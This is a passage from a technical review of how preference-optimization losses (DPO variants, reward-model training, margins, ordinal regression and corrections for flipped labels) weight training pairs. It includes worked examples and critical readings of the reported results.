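| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

They describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, but it did worse in three of the six comparisons, including both chat tasks. Only the first row's results are averaged over several seeds. The starting model generated the responses in these experiments, so there was less mismatch to correct than in Zhou and colleagues' off-policy data.

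Speech synthesis is a harder test because recordings of real speakers are far from what the model would produce. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, the model had a word error rate of 3.87% before preference training. After training on such recordings at β = 0.1, the rate was 4.59% with DPO and 4.81% with WPO. At β = 0.01, it was 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO, so the weights reduced the damage but didn't come close to preventing it.

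Better labels can matter more than weights. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3 trained with labels from a newer reward model. Plain DPO scores 48.2 with those labels, higher than WPO's 45.8 on the older mixed data.

### Why exact ratios are too noisy

Even if dividing by the source probability is correct, it is difficult in practice because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) explains that even a moderate shift between two policies can produce a few enormous weights, which make the gradient very noisy.

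In a simple model, the effective sample size shrinks exponentially with response length. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most token probabilities have changed by less than about 10%. For responses of T tokens, the effective sample size is the number of responses times e^(−0.01T). At 500 tokens, this is 0.7% of the data. A pair contains two such responses, so about 22,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to one pair from the current policy.

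Practical methods therefore shrink or truncate the ratios and accept some bias. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) bounds this bias for reinforcement learning that keeps ratios between 1 − c and 1 + c. If the old policy gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the new one gives it 0.15, the exact ratio is 1.5. With c = 0.2, the ratio is cut to 1.2, so training treats the token as if its new probability were 0.12, which is 0.03 too low. The bound adds up these shortfalls over all tokens.

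*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing truncation in reinforcement learning made the gradient about 200 times as large and changed its direction. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that training remained stable without the correcting ratio as long as there was a limit on policy changes. Without either, training collapsed unless it included a strong KL penalty, so stability there came from limiting the policy's movement rather than from correcting the average.

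### Correcting the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues train a reward model, improve the policy against it with reinforcement learning, and then retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, using importance weights based on how likely the improved policy is to write each pair. This requires no new labels, but the developer must know the source model's probability for every stored response.

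They prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure finds the best reward model for the current policy's answers. With limited data, their bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight. To keep the weights small, they raise each ratio to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. They also replace the old model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of the old and new probabilities.

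On summarization with Pythia 1B, three stages reached a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It is doubtful that the weights account for much of this gain. With an exponent of 0.001, even a pair that the new policy is e^100 times as likely to write has a weight of only e^0.1, or 1.11. The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. A single-seed ablation separates the two changes:

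| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Updated KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the two-stage gain comes from updating the reference. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering β in ordinary reinforcement learning, which helped, but less than their method did.

### Correcting DPO

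Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the DPO loss by both responses' ratios, with the reference policy in the denominator. Their argument concerns the KL penalty. When the log-ratio gap h is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The middle term rewards a larger gap, and the last term restrains it. If the current policy generated both responses, the gradient of the last term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only near the start of training. The importance weights restore the match. In a small example with four possible actions, the two gradients stayed closely aligned at every β when the weights were used, but could point in opposing directions at low β without them.

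The approximation is poor when the policy has moved far, which is when the correction should matter most. At βh = 5, it gives a loss of 1.32, while the true loss is 0.007. The argument fits IPO better because IPO's loss is exactly quadratic.

The weights also slow training as it pushes the losers' probabilities down. In the earlier example, the winner's log-probability rises from −40 to −36 while the loser's falls from −38 to −44. The product of the ratios is e^(4 − 6), so the pair's weight drops to 0.14. As training pushes losers down further, more pairs have weights near zero. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell throughout training, and they compare the effect to early stopping. Rescaling the weights in every batch to average one would remove much of this slowing effect but leave their relative sizes unchanged.

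They cap the weights to limit the variance. Their printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and a constant, which would set a floor, but the text describes a cap. The best cap in their summarization tests was e (about 2.7). At β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse, while the weighted model stopped drifting and kept its performance.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, averaged over three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted model's win rate was 6.3% and DPO's was 5.8%, while χPO, a method with a stronger penalty on drift, reached 6.9%. The weights are exact only if the reference policy generated the stored responses. The AlpacaEval models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models,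 so dividing by the reference policy's probability did not give exact weights.

A similar mismatch occurs at each step as an image generator turns noise into a picture. *SIPO* (2025) applies a separate truncated importance weight at each step.

### Weights on individual tokens

Other methods weight tokens instead of pairs. The name "importance weight" sometimes carries over, but these weights sit inside the logistic function:

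−log σ(β · Σ a_t · (log-ratio of winner's token t) − β · Σ a_t · (log-ratio of loser's token t)).

A weight on the whole loss changes how much a pair counts, while token weights change the margin and with it the implicit reward. Suppose a two-token winner needs a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 and the loser's probabilities stay fixed. With equal weights, the winner's two log-ratios must add up to 10. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first token could supply the whole margin with a log-ratio of 6.7, but the second would need 20.

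Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, show that such a loss corresponds approximately to a KL penalty with the same token weights. Changes to heavily weighted tokens contribute more to the reward but also incur a larger penalty. Their method prompts the reference model to judge which response is better and weights each token by the attention it receives in that judgment. The weights don't depend on the human label, because the prompt hides it and the method averages over both orders of the responses. Models trained this way scored up to 4 points higher on AlpacaEval than SimPO.

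Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) start from importance sampling in *TIS-DPO*. They imagine an ideal dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, and they reweight the real data to imitate it. In their derivation, the correction divides the reward term by w_t but leaves the KL term unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying β by w_t, so the weight appears inside the logistic function.

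The method estimates a token's reward from the log-ratio of its probabilities under two models, one trained to prefer good responses and the other to prefer bad ones, and clamps the estimate to reduce variance. The token's weight rises with this reward in winning responses and falls with it in losing ones. If the constants in the exponent are 1 for winners and −1 for losers, a token with an estimated reward of 0.69 has a weight of 2 in a winning response and 0.5 in a losing one. Because the weights depend on the label, the same response no longer has a single implicit reward.

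Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, point out that several methods fit the general formula. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, and SimPO gives each token a weight of one over the response's length. Their own method gives more weight to tokens that closely resemble tokens in the other response, because they assume that content shared by two answers is likely to be relevant to the question. It also gives both responses the same total weight, which removes one source of length bias. The method improved the length-controlled win rate over DPO by 2.6% to 10.9%.

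In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about shared content, at least in losing responses. A wrong solution may contain many correct steps, and penalizing them can also harm the winning response. They compare the gradient of each losing token with the gradients of winning responses and reduce the penalty on tokens whose gradients point the same way. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 0.97 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks, and it kept improving as β fell, while DPO got worse.

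Part of that gain may come simply from giving losing tokens less weight than winning ones. *GAW-PO* applies the logistic function to a score between −1 and 1, so every losing token gets a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, while winning tokens keep a weight of 1. If the losing tokens' average weight is about one half, raising both responses' log-ratios by 1 raises the quantity inside the loss's logistic function by about 0.5β, so the loss falls, whereas the ordinary DPO loss would not change. The method therefore discourages the policy from making both responses less likely, a common side effect of DPO. Giving every losing token a weight of one half would show how much of the improvement comes from the lower weight and how much from choosing the right tokens.

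## Should strong preferences count for more than slight ones?

Suppose 60% of annotators find response A slightly better than response B, while the other 40% find B much better. Unweighted training learns odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favor of A. If we weight each judgment by its stated strength, 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the odds become (0.6 × 1)/(0.4 × 3) = 0.5, and the policy favors B. At β = 0.1, weighted training divides the reference policy's odds of A against B by 1,024.

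Weighting by strength adds up how strongly annotators prefer each response, instead of counting how many prefer it. A developer may want this, for example if A contains a dangerous mistake that only 40% of annotators noticed. But the sum makes sense only if "much better" means the same thing to everyone. An annotator who picks the top grade out of habit gets three times the influence of one who almost always picks the bottom grade. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between annotators' raw grades at 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

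### Averaging the grades first

Reducing the annotations to one label per pair hides the conflict between the plain and weighted losses. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, scored as +1, and 40% strongly prefer B, scored as −3. The average is −0.6, so the single label favors B. Both losses then agree on the winner, but only because the average already includes the strength of each preference. A majority vote would have produced a label for A.

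Wang and colleagues average only the three most similar grades. If five annotators split three to two as in the example, those three are the slight preferences for A, and the two strong preferences for the other response don't affect the average. They also dropped the 10% of tasks whose three closest grades spanned more than two points, and those whose average rounded to zero. Agreement among the remaining grades was 0.878. The filtering left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were used for training.

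A model that generalizes across pairs can still end up summing intensities. Suppose the data contain many pairs like the one in the example, each graded by five people drawn at random from the same population. About 68% of these pairs get a label for A with weight 1, and 32% get a label for B with weight 3. A model that treats the pairs alike learns a 68% preference for A without weights and a 42% preference for A with them.

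### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using three losses. With d for the winner's reward minus the loser's and m for the stated strength, these are

plain: −log σ(d)

margin: −log σ(d − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(d).

They compare the scaled loss to repeated sampling and argue that a model should learn more from responses known to differ greatly. They also note that the scaled loss, unlike the margin loss, doesn't assume that the reward gap should be at least m.

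They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks and checks whether a model scores the better response higher. Some models started from the plain language model and others from a regression model, which had learned to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4:

| Loss | From scratch | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

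The regression model alone scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on that starting point. On a test of this size, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so the results favor the scaled loss but are not conclusive. When trained from scratch, the model with the scaled loss did better than the one with the plain loss on difficult chat comparisons (83.5 against 80.3) and on safety, but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

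The advantage almost vanished when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses for DPO. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 40.4 for the plain loss, 41.1 for the margin loss and 41.0 for the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, another chat test, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the starting model's 55.7. The researchers take the scaled loss's slight lead on two of their three tests as evidence that strength matters, but the differences are too small to show this. The KL coefficient also differed, at 0.01 for plain DPO and 0.001 for the other two.

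### Inside or outside the logistic function

For Llama 2, Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preferences from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A margin of 3 and a weight of 3 both give a strong preference more influence, but at different stages of training. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the winner's reward above the loser's:

| Current reward gap | Plain loss | Weight of 3 | Margin of 3 |
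|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

A weight of 3 triples the gradient on every pair. A margin of 3 hardly changes the gradient on a badly misranked pair, but multiplies it by up to e³, about 20, on a pair the model already ranks correctly. The margin loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores long after the weighted loss has nearly stopped doing so.

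A margin is also less able than a weight to overturn a majority. In the 60:40 example, with margins of 1 for the slight verdicts and 3 for the strong ones, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.40 in favor of A, which corresponds to a 60% preference, almost the same as an unweighted count gives. At a gap of zero, a margin can at most double a verdict's push, from 0.5 to 1, so the response preferred by a majority of more than two thirds always stays ahead. Weights of 1 and 3 can overturn a majority of up to three quarters.

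Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, bring the margin into DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the implicit reward margin u:

−log σ(u − offset), where offset = α · f(winner's score − loser's score).

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. If each response's implicit reward receives independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then σ(u − offset) is the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by more than the offset, so a label means that the winner is better by at least that amount.

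If f is linear and each response has a fixed score, swapping which response is preferred only changes the offset's sign. The optimal margin is then the annotators' log-odds plus α times the difference in scores, so the offset adds α times its score to each response's reward. The length penalty of Park and colleagues works the same way, with the opposite sign. Meta's margins are never negative, so they don't add a reward in this way.

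Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews and plotted each run's average reward against its KL distance from the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, ODPO produced all the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 7,500, it produced 66% of them. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. This is stronger evidence than a win rate alone because it takes KL into account. But in the review test, the same classifier supplied the offsets and scored the final text, so ODPO had more information about the target than DPO did.

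### Modeling the grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object that scaled losses don't follow from a model of how people assign grades, and this objection applies to margins too. Developers have to choose by hand whether a strong preference counts two or three times as much as a weak one, and choose again whenever the grading scale changes.

Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them along with the rewards. The probability that an annotator's grade lies above a threshold ζ is σ(d − ζ), where d is now the first response's reward minus the second's.

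Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the reward gap is 1. The model then assigns a probability of 18% to the first response being "much better", 20% to "better", 24% to "slightly better", 20% to "equal", and 18% to any preference for the second response. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded grade.

With this loss, a slight preference widens the gap only up to a point. The grade "slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 1, and its probability falls below 2% at a gap of 5. Only the top grade in each direction widens the gap without limit, whereas every grade does so under the scaled loss.

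However, ordinal regression doesn't restore the majority result. With the same thresholds, the loss in the 60:40 example is lowest at a gap of −0.43, so B still wins, though by less than the 0.69 that strength weights produce. The model assumes that all annotators perceive the same underlying gap with some noise, and if so, "much better" is stronger evidence than "slightly better".

Strength weights do little harm under the same assumption. Suppose each annotator perceives the true reward gap plus logistic noise and answers "slightly better" for a perceived gap of up to 1, "better" from 1 to 2 and "much better" above 2. Training with the scaled loss then produces a gap of 1.24 where the true gap is 1, and 2.44 where it is 2. The weighting never reverses a preference, and it stretches both gaps by almost the same factor, which in DPO is like reducing β by about a fifth. The reversal in the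 opening example can happen only if the minority's strong feelings reflect a real difference of opinion rather than noise around a shared one.

When the thresholds are learned, the loss may have no finite optimum. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example falls into its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above one always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds.

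They compared several losses on two datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their most successful version gives both responses mirror-image thresholds. These are its accuracies and those of the scaled loss, in percent:

| Data and model | RM-Bench, scaled | RM-Bench, ordinal | RewardBench, scaled | RewardBench, ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 62.1 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 84.3 |
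| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 60.5 | 63.7 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 | 67.6 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 58.4 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.7 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

The ordinal loss wins all six comparisons on RM-Bench but only three of six on RewardBench. Its average lead is about 1.8 points on each, and most of the RewardBench lead comes from one model.

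The ordinal model's advantage is clearer when the task is to predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. A model trained with the scaled loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, achieved 10.9% and 37.1%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's mistakes are less severe than those of a plain reward model. When the ordinal model ranks two responses wrongly, the average gap between their rewards is 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. But this comparison depends on the scale of the rewards, which the penalty on the thresholds helps to keep small in the ordinal model. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by eight would shrink its average gap by about as much without changing any ranking.

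### Strength from a reward model

Most preference datasets don't record how strong each preference is, but a reward model can estimate it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* takes its weights from a reward model fitted to the training labels, aiming to learn more from close pairs and less from obvious ones.

The method starts with a coefficient c that depends on the size g of the gap between the two scores:

c(g) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k · e^(λ(g − τ))), where k = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

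The developer chooses c_max above 1 and c_min between 0 and 1. The coefficient is near c_max for very close pairs, equals 1 at a gap of τ and approaches c_min for very large gaps. The parameter λ controls how sharply it falls. With h for the winner's score minus the loser's, the weight is

w(h) = σ(c(|h|) · h) / σ(h) if h is above −τ, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the first response's true reward is higher by g, the reward model estimates g correctly, and g is below τ. The first response wins with probability σ(g), and multiplying by its weight gives σ(c · g). The second wins with probability σ(−g), which its weight changes to σ(−c · g). The weighted loss is therefore the ordinary loss for annotators whose reward gap is c · g, so the optimal margin is c · g.

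For a gap of 1 and c = 2, a verdict for the better response has weight 1.20 and a verdict for the worse one has weight 0.44. These weights raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. The method moves weight from the minority verdict to the majority verdict. The average weight over both verdicts is exactly 1 for every pair below τ, so close pairs don't get more total weight.

The paper states a target margin of c · g for all pairs, but its proof works only when the gap g is below τ. Above τ, a verdict for the worse response has weight 1, and the optimal margin is log σ(c · g) − log σ(−g). Since σ(c · g) is at least one half, this margin is at most log 2, or about 0.69, below g. With τ = 7, g = 10 and c = 0.5, the stated target is 5, but the actual optimum is 9.99. The method therefore amplifies close preferences much more than it dampens obvious ones.

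The cutoff at −τ keeps the weight from growing exponentially on verdicts that strongly contradict the reward model. In a stress test with 30% of the labels deliberately reversed, all on pairs with large gaps, the gradients spiked by orders of magnitude without the cutoff. But the cutoff also makes the weights uneven. The test used c_max = 4 and τ = 7. Assuming λ = 1 and c_min = 0, a verdict that contradicts the reward model by 3 has a weight of 0.0002, while one that contradicts it by 7 or more, and so looks most suspicious, has the full weight of 1.

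The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the TL;DR dataset, which contains 97,712 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Across five sampling temperatures, the net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 2 to 11 points against Wu and colleagues' method of changing β by batch.

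An ablation switched off either the amplification or the dampening and compared each version with the model before preference training:

| Version | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0% to 44.9% |
| Dampening only | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Amplification only | 80.0% to 83.0% |

In a direct comparison, the full method beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points when the models always chose the most likely next token, but the two were about equal at temperatures of 0.25 and above.

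Much of the gain could come from a lower effective β. With the settings above, c is 3.97 at a gap of 1 and 3.92 at a gap of 2, so on most pairs the method acts like DPO with β divided by almost four. Raising c_max from 2 to 6 at β = 0.1 increased the net win rate over the starting model from about 39% to 58.7%, as one would expect if DPO just needed a lower β. The search over β for plain DPO stopped at 0.01, but the weighted method can reach lower effective values. Running plain DPO at β = 0.0025 would show how much of the weighted method's advantage remains.

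Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The gaps are 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 2 for A–C, so the method's target margins are c(1), c(1) and 2 · c(2). A policy's margin for A–C must equal the sum of its margins for A–B and B–C, so it can meet all three targets only if c(1) = c(2). But c falls as the gap grows, so no policy can meet all three.

With c_max = 2, c_min = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 3, the targets are 1.76, 1.76 and 2.92, although the first two add up to 3.52. If the three pairs are equally common, training settles at 1.65, 1.65 and 3.29. The policy therefore amplifies the large gap by a factor of 1.65 instead of the intended 1.46.

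With c_max = 4 and τ = 7, the conflict almost disappears, because the first two targets add up to 7.94 and the third is 7.84. But then c is nearly constant, and the method is close to DPO with a different β. The more c varies between pairs, the less a policy can follow it on prompts with several responses.

### Giving large gaps more weight

Other methods start from the opposite idea, that a model learns most from pairs that are far apart. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, use it in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses and a reward model picks the winners. They weight each pair by

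σ(β_2 · (winner's reward − loser's reward)),

where β_2 controls the sensitivity to the gap. The reward model always picks the response with the higher score, so the gap is never negative and the weight lies between 0.5 and 1. The opposite verdict never occurs, so the weight affects only how fast the policy learns each pair, and by at most a factor of two.

GPT-4 scored each model by comparing its answers with those of Zephyr-7B-beta, an existing model trained with ordinary DPO. With the same training settings, the weighted model scored higher than the unweighted one and reached the same score sooner. The method's headline speedup of 1.27 to 1.56 times comes from generating fewer responses, not from the weighting. Generating responses takes 72% of the time in online DPO, and Chen and colleagues generate new ones only for the prompts where the current responses have the lowest rewards.

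Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea, using a weight that grows with the gap between two confidence-based grades. They train a model to judge pairs of answers by writing out its reasoning, and they match its correct judgments with incorrect ones. Their loss, called M-DPO, weights each matched pair of judgments by log(1 + e^(α · gap)), where the gap between the grades is 2, 3 or 4. With α = 1, the weights are 2.13, 3.05 and 4.02. The largest weight is never more than twice the smallest, whatever the value of α.

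In the ablation, a judge trained with this loss was correct 83.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO on sampled judgments. A gain of 17.7 points is surprisingly large for a mild weight that doesn't depend on the label, so it needs replication.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, work on routing and packing problems. In one of them, a program has to choose which places to visit on a limited travel budget, and each place is worth a known reward. The model samples several solutions to the same problem, and the better one of each pair gets a weight of

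1 + λ · (reward gap / average reward gap).

The tested version also includes the reversed verdict, always with weight 1, so its optimal margin is finite and equals log(1 + λ · gap/average gap). With λ = 1, this is 0.69 for an average gap, 1.39 for a gap three times as large and 0 for a tie. The margin here is a multiple of the difference in the two solutions' log-probabilities, because the method has no reference policy. The unweighted baseline leaves out the reversed verdict, so it keeps increasing the margin without limit, even for near-ties. The comparison therefore changes both the weighting and whether the reversed verdict is included.

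On problems with 100 places, the weighted model beat Compass, a conventional solver, by 0.46% and the unweighted model beat it by 0.38%. The gap between the two models was much larger on problems with 500 places, a size they hadn't trained on. There, the weighted model's reward was 7.7% below that of Compass and the unweighted model's was 56% below. But the two models did about equally well on a related problem of the same size with uncertain rewards.

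Zhang and colleagues also explain why the size of the reward gap might matter. Reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward pushes two sampled solutions apart in proportion to the difference in their rewards. An unweighted preference loss lacks this factor, and adding the weight partly restores it. They offer this as motivation and don't claim that it guarantees better solutions.

### Why opposite rules can both help

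These rules conflict less than they seem to because they change different things. *Margin Adaptive DPO* raises the target margin of a close pair but leaves its average weight at 1. The weights used by Chen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues change how much a pair counts, but not which response it favors. A developer could use both kinds of rule in the same loss.

"Large gap" also has several meanings. For Zhao and colleagues, the gap is largest when one judgment is confident and correct and the other is confident and wrong. Their weighting therefore emphasizes the model's most confident mistakes, which other researchers would call hard examples.

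Whether strong preferences should count for more probably depends most on the source of the labels. When people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, they agree more often as the difference in reward grows. Their labels therefore already reflect the size of that gap, and weighting by it counts the same information twice. An automatic scorer always picks the better response, so small and large gaps produce identical labels. In this case, weighting by the gap can restore information that the labels left out. The methods of Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use such scorers.

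A developer could test this explanation by labeling the same responses twice, once with human verdicts and once with a scorer that always picks the higher-scoring response. If the explanation is right, weights that favor large gaps should help more with the scorer's labels.

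## Can weights undo wrong labels?

Weights that favor one response over the other are usually a hazard, but they can be useful when labels are wrong. The developer then wants to change the objective so that the model learns the reward it would have learned from correct labels. Wrong labels may be common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found incorrect or ambiguous preferences in 20% to 40% of the data, whether people or language models labeled it.

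### What random flips do to the margin

Suppose each verdict has a probability ε of being reversed by accident, whichever response won. If η is the true preference rate, the rate in the data is

q = (1 − ε) · η + ε · (1 − η).

With a true rate of 0.9 and 20% flips, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The margin that DPO learns falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the verdicts flip, so random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. Strong preferences lose the most:

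| True rate | Rate after 20% flips | True margin | Margin that DPO learns | Weight ratio that restores the true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 25.7 |

The last column is the true odds divided by the observed odds, because a weight ratio multiplies the learned odds.

Counting verdicts gives the same answer. Of 100 verdicts on the 90% pair, 74 favor the first response (72 genuine, 2 flipped) and 26 favor the second (8 genuine, 18 flipped). If each verdict's weight is the chance that it is genuine, verdicts for the first response get 72/74 = 0.97 and verdicts for the second get 8/26 = 0.31, a ratio of 3.16. The weighted counts are then 72 and 8, which gives the true 90%.

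Correcting wrong labels with weights is circular because it requires knowing what the labels are meant to tell us. The larger weight has to go to verdicts for the response that is truly better, and its size depends on how much better that response is. If each pair has many judgments and the flip rate ε is known, the true preference rate is η = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the observed rate. But most datasets have one verdict per pair, so the missing information has to come from similar pairs, another judge or the model being trained.

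Giving doubtful pairs less weight, whichever response won, avoids the circularity but leaves the optimal margin at 1.05. The lower weight helps only when the policy treats noisy and clean pairs alike. Suppose the true rate is 90% everywhere, but half the pairs have no flipped labels and the other half have 40% flipped. The observed rates are then 90% and 58%, and a policy with a single margin for both learns 74%. A weight of 0.1 on the noisy half raises this to 87%. A policy that can tell the two halves apart would still learn 58% on the noisy half.

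### Corrections that need only the flip rate

**Label smoothing.** Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each verdict as partly a verdict for the other response:

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(u)] + ε · [−log σ(−u)].

Here u is the recorded winner's margin. When a pair has only one verdict, the method helps by giving u a finite target. With ε = 0.2, training moves the predicted rate towards 80% instead of towards certainty.

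Smoothing, however, in effect flips the labels a second time instead of undoing the first flips. On the pair with an observed rate of 74%, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 64%, which is even further from the true 90%.

**Robust DPO.** Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the second term and rescale:

{(1 − ε) · [−log σ(u)] − ε · [−log σ(−u)]} / (1 − 2ε).

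With ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the swapped label gets −0.33. Averaged over the verdicts on the pair, the total weight on the first response winning is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9, which is the true rate. The method avoids the circularity because the formula uses only the flip rate, not which response is better.

Since −log σ(−u) equals −log σ(u) + u, both methods add a linear term to the ordinary DPO loss. Label smoothing adds ε · u, which reduces the pull on the margin by a constant. Robust DPO subtracts ε · u/(1 − 2ε), which increases it by a constant. With 40% of labels flipped, the increase is 2, whereas the pull in ordinary DPO never exceeds 1. Because this added pull doesn't shrink as the margin grows, the margin on a pair with a single verdict keeps growing at a steady rate. The method relies on opposite verdicts on the same or similar pairs to cancel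 most of the added pull.

The flip rate also has to be right for each pair. If the developer assumes 30% flips when the observed preference rate is 74%, the formula gives a true preference rate of (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4, or 110%, and the loss has no minimum. The loss also has no minimum for a unanimous pair with no label errors if the assumed flip rate is above zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as much data when 20% are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are. They tested robust DPO on movie reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. It earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing scored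 0.83. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model instead. The final policy then scored 0.78 without any correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. A sentiment classifier chose the winners in these data, so before the flips the better review always won and there was no honest disagreement to preserve.

**The exact likelihood.** A third option is to put the flip rate inside the logarithm:

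−log[(1 − ε) · σ(u) + ε · σ(−u)].

Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased. On average it does differ from the clean DPO loss, but its minimum is in the right place, because the expression in brackets matches the observed 74% exactly when σ(u) is 90%. Its gradient is that of DPO with a detached weight of

(1 − 2ε) · σ(u) / [ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(u)].

At the example's optimum, this weight is 0.73 for verdicts for the first response and 0.23 for verdicts against it, again a ratio of 3.16. The model being trained supplies the missing estimate of which response is better.

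### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted a method that doesn't need a flip rate. They started from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst data distribution within a set distance of the real one. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimizes

−β′ · log(average of σ(u)^(1/β′)),

where the average runs over the dataset and β′ is a new parameter, separate from DPO's β. The gradient is that of DPO with weights proportional to σ(u)^(1/β′). As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, smaller values of this parameter shift the weight more sharply towards pairs whose labels the model already favors.

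Wu and colleagues choose the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case rather than the worst. A worst-case objective would give the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss, which in noisy data include many of the flipped ones. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets a weight of about 2 and the flipped pair almost 0, whereas a worst-case objective would give the flipped pair nearly all the weight.

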